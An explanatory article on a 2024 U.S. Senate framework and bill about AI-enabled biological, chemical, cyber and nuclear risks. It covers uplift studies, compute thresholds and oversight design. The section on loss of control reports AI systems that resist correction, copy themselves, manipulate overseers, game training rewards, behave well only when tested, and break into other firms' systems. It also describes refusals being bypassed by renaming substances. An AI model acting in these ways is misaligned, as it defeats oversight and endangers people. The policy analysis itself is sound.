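# The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework on extreme AI risks

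## The letter of April 2024 and the senators who wrote it

The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework is a proposal for federal oversight of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models in the United States. Senators Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine) published it in April 2024. It addresses the threat that AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, which the senators called "extreme risks". In December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire) turned the proposal into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 5616). The bill died about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

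Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King attached the two-page framework to a three-page letter dated April 16, 2024. They addressed it to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, the two Democrats and two Republicans who led the Senate's working group on AI. Over the previous year the group had held "AI Insight Forums", where executives and researchers briefed senators, and it was now preparing a plan for legislation. Romney and his co-signers asked the group to include measures against catastrophic weapons in any comprehensive plan. They acknowledged other worries about AI (disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections, jobs) and wrote that their proposal would supplement measures to address those. They also described the letter as an attempt to start a dialogue, and Romney's office took public comments until May 17.

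### Frontier models, compute and the standing of a framework

A frontier model is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models of its time. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples, and a single one can write, translate, program and answer questions about chemistry. Developers make these models through training, in which a computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

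The senators set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take a little over three years to perform that many, which is why developers run many thousands of specialised chips at once.

Neither the letter nor the framework had legal force. Any senator can send a letter, and a framework only outlines what a bill might contain. A bill is a full text in statutory language that a member formally introduces. It normally becomes law when both houses pass it and the president signs it, and it lapses if both houses have not passed it by the end of the two-year Congress. AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, mistakenly lists the framework as "enacted", with the date April 16, 2024, in its entry *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). The senators released their letter that day, but Congress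 did not enact the framework.

### The four senators

The sponsors came to AI largely through national security work. Romney was the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight, and had already announced that he would retire. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee. Moran sat on the Select Committee on Intelligence. King sat on Reed's committee and chaired its subcommittee on strategic forces, whose work includes nuclear weapons. He also co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which drew up a strategy for national cyber defence. His office reported in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024) that dozens of the commission's recommendations had become law.

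The four senators emphasized different things in the statements that accompanied the release. Romney spoke of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large". Moran began with innovation and strategic advantage, then turned to extreme risks. Reed was the only one to mention ethical issues. All four thought the United States had to keep its lead over foreign adversaries while guarding against misuse, and that shared view probably did much to make a bipartisan text possible.

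### The hearings of September 2023

In the letter, the senators relied on two Senate hearings from September 2023. The more important was the emerging-threats subcommittee's hearing on September 19, which Hassan chaired with Romney as ranking member (official record, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

Romney (2023) had already raised the framework's central idea in his prepared *Opening Statement*, where he asked whether the country should consider a licensing regime for the most advanced models, who should issue the licences and who should need them. The framework of April 2024 includes a licence and defines who would need one, but the senators still offered four options for who should issue it.

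He was blunter at the hearing. He said he was among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, and he doubted that 76-year-olds who could barely use their smartphones would work out how to regulate it. He said a chief executive facing such a threat would put someone in charge and let that person hire the experts. He then asked the witnesses where in the government such a person should sit.

The fullest answer came from Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, who had earlier worked on technology and national security at the White House. Alstott agreed with Senator Young, later one of the letter's addressees, that most uses of AI already fall under some agency's authority, such as the Department of Transportation's for self-driving cars. But he saw a few exceptions. He said no part of the government had clear authority to stop someone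 who was about to release a model that would predictably get millions of people killed. The best available explanation for the framework's narrowness is that the four senators wanted to fill this gap in federal power and left the rest of AI policy to others.

Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, also proposed that security rules could begin with models trained on more than 10^26 operations, which he described as several times larger than any system made before. The same figure appeared in a presidential order about six weeks later. In their letter, the senators cited his testimony on the danger and the gap in authority, but they credited the threshold to the order. His plan and theirs are similar enough that his probably influenced theirs, though the similarity does not prove it.

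Three of Alstott's six recommendations, on chips, training and release, have counterparts in the framework. The senators left out the other three, which were a protected channel for companies and government to share safety problems, and two measures to vet the customers and screen the products of firms that synthesise genetic material. They therefore proposed to address biological weapons by regulating AI models, but not the laboratory supply chain. Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had told the same hearing that DNA screening probably deserved a higher priority than the information chatbots give out, since that information was already easy to obtain.

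Hassan did not sign the April letter. At the time of the hearing in September 2023, she was working on her own framework, which would support research into AI that criminals cannot easily abuse and that cannot easily behave in unexpected, harmful ways. She wanted eventually to restrict AI hardware to running only systems that met this standard. Murdick replied that, to his knowledge, there was no clear direction for building such a restriction into hardware. Hassan's work with Romney on the subcommittee, and her statement that she too was more focused on the downsides, may explain why she joined the bill in December 2024. This is an inference, since the hearing took place more than a year before the bill existed and neither senator gave that reason there.

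The Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held the other hearing on September 7, 2023. The senators took from it a warning by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, one of the Department of Energy's research centres, that a small group working in secret with powerful AI could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Stevens (2023) spent most of the eight pages of *Testimony of Rick Stevens* arguing instead that the department should build advanced AI itself, in a project on the scale of the one that produced the atomic bomb. He also said its laboratories could develop methods for assessing other developers' models and make those methods available to regulators.

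At that hearing, according to Rev's unofficial transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, King read out a poem that ChatGPT had just written about two colleagues. He then asked whether AI could shorten the queue for connecting power plants to the grid and whether Congress could require labels on AI-made content. He did not focus on weapons. The letter quotes from the energy hearing, but most of the framework's design corresponds to what the subcommittee heard twelve days later.

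### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, based on powers that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. A later president can cancel it by signing another order.

As the senators summarised Biden's executive order, it required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, to write guidance on evaluating whether AI could enable cyber or biological harm. It required the Department of Energy to develop tools for assessing whether a model's output could lead to nuclear, chemical, biological or similar threats. Developers had to inform the Department of Commerce about models above an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, as did cloud companies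 when a foreign customer used their machines to train a model of that size. A developer that had filed its reports did not need the government's approval to release its model.

The four senators asked Congress for "a permanent framework". They adopted the order's threshold as a starting point and wanted regular reviews of whether it still fitted the technology, so the authority would be permanent but the threshold could change. They also went well beyond the order by proposing a licence. Their worry that the order would not last proved sound when President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, the same month their own bill lapsed.

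### Whether it was the first

*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Senator Jack Reed's office, introduced the proposal as the "first congressional framework to deal exclusively with the extreme risks" of future advanced models. Senators Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) and Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri), the leaders of the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, had announced a rival framework seven months earlier, on September 8, 2023. Inside Global Tech (2023) reported that Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable AI protections.

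Blumenthal and Hawley had already proposed that an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Their plan, which the same database reproduces as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies to test their models before deployment and report serious incidents. It would also let victims sue AI companies, ban sexual deepfakes of real people, require labels on AI-generated fakes and strictly limit AI products involving children. Its section on national security is about keeping advanced models and chips away from China, Russia and other adversaries, and does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

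The claim holds against the Blumenthal–Hawley proposal because of the word "exclusively." Romney and his colleagues took the existing idea of licensing advanced AI and narrowed it to four threats and to models that did not yet exist. The Blumenthal–Hawley proposal would have covered a product already on sale. The April framework also did not provide for lawsuits over bias or privacy, to which a company might have objected.

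### The framework in outline

The framework would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. For these models, the senators proposed controls at three points, similar to those Alstott had described.

| Stage | Alstott, September 2023 | The framework, April 2024 |
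|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Operators of large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them and vet anyone running a very large computation | Firms that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI report big purchases or heavy use and vet their customers, especially foreign ones |
| Development | Developers protect models from theft and leaks; independent assessors check for risks before and during training | Developers notify the overseer before training, build in safeguards against the four threats and meet cybersecurity standards |
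| Deployment | A safety review precedes release; an unsafe model could be held back until its developer fixes it | Developers pass an evaluation and obtain a licence, whose tier determines how widely they may share the model |

The fourth part is the oversight body, for which the senators listed a new interagency committee, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and a new agency as options. They modeled the committee on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for security risks. At the September hearing, Alstott had named Commerce, Energy, an independent agency and the Department of Homeland Security. The framework leaves out only Homeland Security, which Romney had said at the hearing already had "so much on their plate".

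Whichever body Congress chose would need AI scientists and engineers, and weapons and security specialists on loan from other agencies, and would report to Congress on new risks. As Beal-Cvetko (2024) noted in *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*, the letter contained few specifics. The senators attached no penalties or budget to any of these duties, and parts of the text, including the choice of overseer, describe only what Congress "could" do.

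## The four weapon risks it covers and the risks it leaves out

The senators left open who would oversee AI, but they specified that the evaluation before a frontier model's release would "only consider" whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They were concerned about misuse, in which a person uses a model to help make a weapon or carry out an attack. In their letter, they named terrorists and hostile states as the likely perpetrators.

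The senators' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* kept this approach and added radiological threats, which involve spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The evaluation would look for outputs that raised any of the five risks above the baseline, meaning what a person could already do without such a model. The official in charge could not require developers to test for anything else. Mandatory standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, could address only these risks.

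The sponsors did not define the four risks. Their letter described an extreme risk as the development of a weapon, but the bill's operative sections refer only to "risks" and set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A cyber risk could therefore be anything from a convincing phishing email to an attack on a power grid. An order prohibiting a release would require a finding of risk "to national security", which would presumably exclude the phishing email, but the official would still have to decide what counts as a risk in most cases.

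The limit on testing would also exclude other risks the senators acknowledged in their letter, such as fraud, bias, election interference and job losses. They wrote that "considering solutions to these problems will be important" but proposed none. The December bill doesn't list these risks, and its findings mention only "a broad spectrum of risks". The bill would not require developers to test whether a model screens job applicants unfairly or writes convincing scam letters, though existing laws on discrimination and fraud would still apply.

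### Biological weapons

The senators drew on more research about biological threats than about the others. Members of both parties had already expressed alarm in July 2023, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Judiciary subcommittee that AI could help unskilled people develop biological weapons, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

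The least rigorous study in the letter is *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), a classroom exercise by Emily Soice and colleagues. They split a class of non-scientists into three groups and gave them an hour to get chatbots to guide them through obtaining an agent likely to cause a pandemic. They acknowledged that this was not a rigorous experiment. The students could also use search engines, and no group worked without chatbots, so the exercise cannot show how much the chatbots added.

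Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, did more systematic work when Anthropic hired it to test the chatbot Claude for more than 150 hours, as Semafor reported in *AI assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. In *Written Statement*, Casagrande (2023), the firm's executive chair, told a Senate AI forum that staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology wrote several dozen questions for the tests, covering every step towards a biological weapon, and asked each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Versions simulating the models of several months or a year earlier did significantly worse, and Casagrande inferred that the next generation would make fewer errors.

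He acknowledged that the tests could not show whether the knowledge was enough to help an attacker, or whether a chatbot supplied it better than a search engine or a library. Answering that requires a comparison group.

The RAND Corporation ran such a comparison with Gryphon in the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes twelve teams of three researchers who played attackers in four scenarios, one involving a doomsday cult. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and no more than 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Eight experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

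The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with chatbots 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to use. The members of a team mattered more than their tools. An extra team with long experience of chatbots scored highest, at 5.24, and Mouton and colleagues attributed its strong biology score mainly to careful reading of published research.

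This is weak evidence of safety. With only four teams in the comparison group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. One of the two chatbots also refused to answer many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, questioned whether researchers should rely so heavily on statistical significance. He pointed out that OpenAI's similar experiment found no significant effect only because of a statistical correction.

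The senators' use of the RAND work is also open to criticism. Their letter cites only the preliminary 2023 report, to support the statement that some models could produce outputs that assist an attack. That was a fair account of the preliminary findings, but the letter omits the finished study's finding of no measurable benefit. RAND had announced that result in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), on January 25, almost three months before the senators released their letter. The senators did acknowledge that a dedicated person could find much of this information online, but they argued that the danger lay in gathering it into one tool that non-experts could use with simple prompts.

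*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test of that argument, run in 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The others had only the internet. The participants' only training was in safety rules and how to use a language model. Their tasks together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus was one that scientists use to deliver genes.

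The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). AI users also had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models did badly at assembling DNA, often producing wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

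So few people finished that the main comparison could not have detected a small effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little but did not make them experts in virology. How reassuring this is depends on how many people would try, since even a small improvement matters if the result is a pandemic.

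The models have improved since then, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the 2026 models. The newer evidence comes from developers' own tests, such as Anthropic's published assessments of whether its new models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. These are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger. The earlier trial also covered only novices. Casagrande had told the Senate forum that chatbots could also help experienced scientists with parts of an attack outside their training, so a small benefit for novices does not rule out a larger one for a capable group.

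### Chemical weapons

For chemistry, the letter relied on researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to web search, technical manuals and a laboratory robot. Asked to perform two standard reactions, the system looked up the conditions, calculated the quantities and wrote the robot's instructions. It got the name of one device wrong and corrected it after checking the manual. The robot then ran the procedure and produced the right compounds.

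The safety test was smaller and involved no lab work. Boiko and colleagues asked the system to make substances drawn from lists of illegal drugs and known chemical weapons. In four of 11 cases, it produced a synthesis plan and tried to look up how to carry it out. It refused the other seven. It rejected mustard gas at once, but it refused five of the others only after searching the web and learning what the substance was. The researchers warned that a user could get around these refusals by renaming the ingredients.

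Because the list mixed drugs with weapons, the four plans do not measure how much the system could help with a chemical attack. The researchers also had no comparison group, and a written plan does not show whether someone could obtain the ingredients or survive the work. Their more lasting contribution was to show that a model linked to laboratory equipment could carry out chemistry as well as describe it. The 2025 trial of novices did not include chemical weapons, so it does not provide the missing evidence.

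### Cyberattacks

The senators' case on cyber threats rested mostly on officials' judgement. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office had predicted "larger-scale, faster, efficient, and more evasive cyber attacks". The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, had said it would not take attackers long to develop more powerful tools with AI. The agencies may have had classified evidence, but the statements the senators quoted were forecasts, unsupported by any test that an outsider could check. The senators also acknowledged that AI could help defenders.

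Testers can check such claims directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures advanced models' cyber skills in simulated attacks. A model that succeeds in a simulation may still fail against real defenders, and a developer's filters can make misuse harder.

Such tests are more informative for cyber than for the other threats, because a computer attack happens entirely in software and a model can attempt the whole attack under test. A biological attack requires hands-on work, equipment and materials, and the novices had trouble turning good answers into successful experiments.

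### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The evidence on nuclear weapons was the thinnest. The letter describes one test, in which Korda, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, got a chatbot to produce instructions for a dirty bomb. In the passage the senators quoted, he noted that the information was broadly available online, though further questions had produced more precise estimates. He worried that a would-be terrorist might not know where to look. The letter doesn't mention any comparison between using the chatbot and using a search engine.

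A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, so it is not a nuclear weapon. The senators had used dirty bombs as an example to support their nuclear category, but the framework's list did not clearly cover them. The bill added radiological threats, which closed that gap and matched its categories to those in Biden's executive order.

A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which very few organisations outside governments could make or steal, so lack of information is a smaller part of the obstacle than it is for biological weapons. The reason to keep nuclear threats on the list is how bad the outcome would be, as there is little evidence so far that chatbots make it more likely.

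### The objection: loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans, called the framework "an excellent first step" in comments sent on May 17, 2024 (MIRI, 2024). It mainly asked the senators to also cover harm from the behaviour of AI systems themselves, which could be catastrophic even if everyone using them meant well. It called these "risks from model autonomy" and warned that failing to monitor them could make loss of control more likely.

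The argument starts from the fact that developers cannot tell from a model's parameters how it will act in a new situation. MIRI gave the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023, though Microsoft had not intended it to. The damage was minor because the system could do little. A more capable and independent system might launch a cyberattack to obtain resources, copy its own parameters to a less secure computer or manipulate the people in charge of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to watch for such behaviour.

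Three days later, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made a similar case in the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They gave two reasons why well-meaning developers could end up with a system that pursues the wrong goal. The reward used in training usually captures only part of what developers want, so the system may learn to earn the reward without doing what they intended. Training data also doesn't cover every situation the system will later meet. A sufficiently capable system could then resist correction, for example by copying itself across many servers like a computer worm. The researchers added that companies and governments might still hand important decisions to AI, because checking its work is slow and their competitors would skip the checks.

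MIRI wanted tests from the training stage onward, since a model could do damage while its developer was still training it or using it internally. If this is right, an evaluation just before release comes too late. Under the bill, deploying a model means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, and the evaluation and any ban apply only to that step. The red-teaming standards would apply during training, but only for the five listed risks. The timing matters in practice, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026.

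MIRI also commented on the framework's safeguards. It wanted the compute threshold to fall over time, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability was halving about every eight months. It asked for outside audits so that companies would not evaluate themselves. It warned that anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. This applies to misuse as much as to autonomy, and it makes any safety test less reliable for a model that its developer intends to publish in full.

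The sponsors did not adopt the main recommendation. An advocacy group that supported the bill nevertheless presented the bill as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment" (MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its makers intended. The description is only partly right, because the bill's definition of red-teaming covers "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" only when they relate to the five risks. A model that hacked into computers without instructions would count as a cyber risk, but one that lied to its operators or evaded a shutdown would be covered only if it also raised one of the five.

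### The case for a short list

The senators never published a full defence of their list, but its political appeal is clear. Both parties already want to keep terrorists away from weapons of mass destruction, while disagreements over bias or disinformation often follow party lines. Loss of control was contentious because experts disagreed about whether the risk was real. An IBM executive told a Senate briefing that she did not think AI was an existential risk, as Roll Call reported in *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. Even Bengio and colleagues, who took the danger seriously, acknowledged that there was no consensus on how such risks arise.

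Romney seems to have been open to covering more risks. He told Roll Call that he wanted restrictions on actions that could lead to "existential, or health, or other serious consequences". He probably settled for a list his co-sponsors could agree on.

The list also matched the expertise the government already had. Under the bill, the Office would coordinate with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, among others, and each would lend it staff. These agencies had worked on weapons, disease and computer security for years, but in 2024 no department had comparable experience with AI systems that act against their operators' intentions.

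The argument from measurement has some force, since loss of control is harder to test for than misuse, but misuse is hard to measure too. For misuse, a regulator can give one group a model and another the internet, and compare what they achieve. Loss of control has no such comparison group, and MIRI itself wrote that testing for autonomy was much harder, since the tester has to find everything a model can do, including things no user would ask for. A capable system might also behave well only while being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warned. But even for misuse, the trial of novices took 153 people and eight weeks of laboratory work, and its estimate still ranged from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. A regulator with 90 days to complete a review could not wait for an experiment like that with each new model, and would have to rely on question-and-answer tests of the kind Casagrande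 had said were not enough.

Regulation was also possible without a decisive test. Because tests can easily miss a danger, Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to present a structured argument, with evidence, that a system would stay within acceptable limits, as companies in aviation and medical devices already do. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator would still need experts who could spot a bad argument, but the difficulty of measuring loss of control would be a weaker reason to leave it out.

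The ban on other tests is the hardest part of the bill to defend. The sponsors could have required tests for five risks and let the Office add more as evidence accumulated. Instead, the Office could only study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report to Congress, with the first report due up to three years after enactment. Congress would then have to pass another law before the Office could require any test for loss of control, a risk that later federal bills have included from the start. The restriction would reassure companies that the Office could not gradually take over the rest of AI policy, and it may have been necessary to win Republican support. But it would also fix in law a list of dangers drawn up in 2024, even though the sponsors expected the technology to change quickly enough that the bill's compute threshold would need review every two years.

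## Which models, data centres and chip sales would be covered

The bill's duties for AI developers all depend on its definition of a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model". In the text that the U.S. Congress published, a covered model must meet three conditions. Its developer must have trained it with more than 10^26 operations, users in the United States must have access to it, and it must be either general-purpose or built for work in biology, chemistry, cyber capabilities, nuclear development or radioactive materials.

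### The definition of a covered model

The compute condition counts the "total quantity" of training operations but does not define what the total includes. Developers usually train a general model and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The word "total" suggests that both stages count. It is less clear whether the total includes the operations a large model performs to produce training data for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. If it doesn't, a company could release a distilled model that stayed under the threshold but had many of the larger model's abilities.

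The bill also counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. A small firm that fine-tuned a covered open-weight model for its own business would apparently have the same duties to test and secure it as the company that built it. That fits badly with the sponsors' stated wish not to keep new entrants out.

The condition on a model's purpose is broadly worded but probably narrow in effect. The framework listed bioengineering and chemical engineering, while the bill refers to biology and chemistry in general, which would include a model that predicts protein shapes for drug companies. But a specialised model would also have to exceed 10^26 operations, and biology models have generally used far less compute than chatbots. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The bill has no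 such threshold, so it would not have covered most AI tools built for biology, although the senators had gathered more research on biological weapons than on any other threat.

The access condition extends the rules to foreign developers, so a Chinese company that offered its model to Americans would have the same duties as an American one. But the condition also conflicts with the duty to evaluate a covered model before release. No outside user has access at that stage, so on a literal reading the model is not yet covered. The sponsors cannot have intended this, because their definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run. A court would probably count the company's own American staff as users, or read the condition as including planned access. The framework had no access condition, so it avoided this problem.

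The senators had promised in the framework to re-evaluate the threshold regularly. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would send Congress recommended changes to the definition, "if any", at least every two years, based on how models' capabilities could increase the five risks. Neither the Secretary nor the Office could change the definition, so changing it would require a new law.

### How the threshold ages

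A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability each year, because better algorithms and data let developers achieve the same results with less compute. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations to train in April 2024 needs 10^26 / *g*^*t* operations *t* years later. In December 2026, *t* is about 2.67.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in December 2026 | Share of the 2024 amount | Share after one two-year review period |
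|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | about a sixth | a quarter |
| 3-fold | 5.3 × 10^24 | about a nineteenth | a ninth |
| 6-fold | 8.4 × 10^23 | about a 120th | a thirty-sixth |

If the computation needed to match a given model halved every eight months, as MIRI estimates, it would fall to a sixteenth, close to the 3-fold case. At that rate, a developer could match a 2024 model at the senators' threshold while staying below even the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, which is ten times lower.

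The true rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, from research published in 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a central estimate of about 6-fold. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability. They isolated the effect of compute by looking at three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family shared the same algorithms and data. Multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) raised ability by 0.168 points on average. At the frontier, better methods alone added about 0.297 points a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6.

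That result depends heavily on which model family the 0.168 comes from. Two of the three families gave yearly gains of 4- and 5-fold, but Llama 3.1 gave 20-fold, and the full range ran from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure. A yearly gain of 3- to 6-fold therefore seems reasonable as a working assumption but too imprecise to write into law.

Efficiency may also improve unevenly. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain could be only 20-fold for small models trained with 10^16 operations. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design on which today's chatbots are based. If progress comes in jumps like this, a threshold could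 remain suitable for years and then become outdated within months.

Although efficiency is improving, developers are also using more compute. The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the first model in its database to exceed this level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The bill would therefore have covered no publicly known model when the senators introduced it, which fits their aim of regulating future models. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

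Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but it marks the estimate "Speculative", and the likely range, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, includes the threshold. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published how much compute they used for training. Most of those models very probably exceed the threshold, but a regulator could not prove it without access to the companies' records.

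The threshold would thus cover more models each year, but it could miss some that are as capable as those it was meant to catch. MIRI wanted the threshold to fall over time so that it would still catch such models. Others worry more about the growing number of models covered, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26. The European law provides for updates to its threshold but has no formula for making them. Under S. 5616, Congress would have to find time among its other business to change the threshold, even if everyone agreed on the change.

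### Whether compute is the right test

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know before training whether the rules will apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. A high threshold also exempts almost all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each does so once or twice a year. This narrow coverage was a strong argument to senators who wanted to restrain the largest developers without burdening start-ups or universities.

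But training compute is a poor measure of danger. It doesn't reflect how widely a model spreads or what people use it for, and models that process different kinds of data need very different amounts of it. The bill also doesn't count the computing a model does after training, though a model can now improve its answers by reasoning at length or by producing many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. That hundredfold reduction is about as large as the effect of 32 months of progress at 6-fold a year.

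*Beyond Training* also describes ways a developer could get frontier abilities from a training run below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. A developer could use these methods openly and legally. A dishonest developer could also understate its compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no existing regime can independently check the reported figure by technical means. Data-centre operators may be able to verify it, but nobody has yet built a system for doing so.

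Defenders of the threshold can reply that it does not need to predict danger accurately. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that compute may work best as an inexpensive first filter for identifying developers that deserve closer scrutiny. The bill uses it partly in this way, since a covered model would still have its capabilities evaluated. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would lose time and money on tests but could then release it. However, the Office could not demand an evaluation of a dangerous model below the threshold, so this defence does not address that case.

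A revenue threshold would be simpler to administer, and developers could not avoid it by training more efficiently. It would exempt small firms, whereas a compute threshold does so only while large training runs remain expensive. But it could cover a company with high revenue that makes only harmless models, and miss a well-funded new laboratory that has a dangerous model but no sales. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes general thresholds based on the developer rather than the model as undesirable at present.

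A capability test would measure what the senators cared about. But someone would have to test a model to know whether the law applied to it, and a developer could not know the result before training. If every developer had to run biological and cyber tests to find out whether it was exempt, the law would burden many more companies than the senators intended. It would have been more practical to keep the compute threshold and let the Office add a smaller model when there was good evidence that it raised one of the five risks. The sponsors came close to this by asking Commerce to base its recommendations on capabilities, but they left the decision with Congress.

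### Data centres

The bill would also require owners to report any "covered data center", meaning a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second. This capacity fits reasonably well with the bill's model threshold of 10^26 operations. At full speed, a facility of this size would reach that total in about 11.6 days. No training run uses every chip at full speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% use, the run would take about 29 days.

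The executive order applied to clusters that met both a minimum computing speed and a minimum networking speed of 100 gigabits a second. The bill's wording is "including those connected by" such networking, which makes the networking speed an example rather than a requirement. A facility of the same capacity that only ran finished models for customers would probably have to report too.

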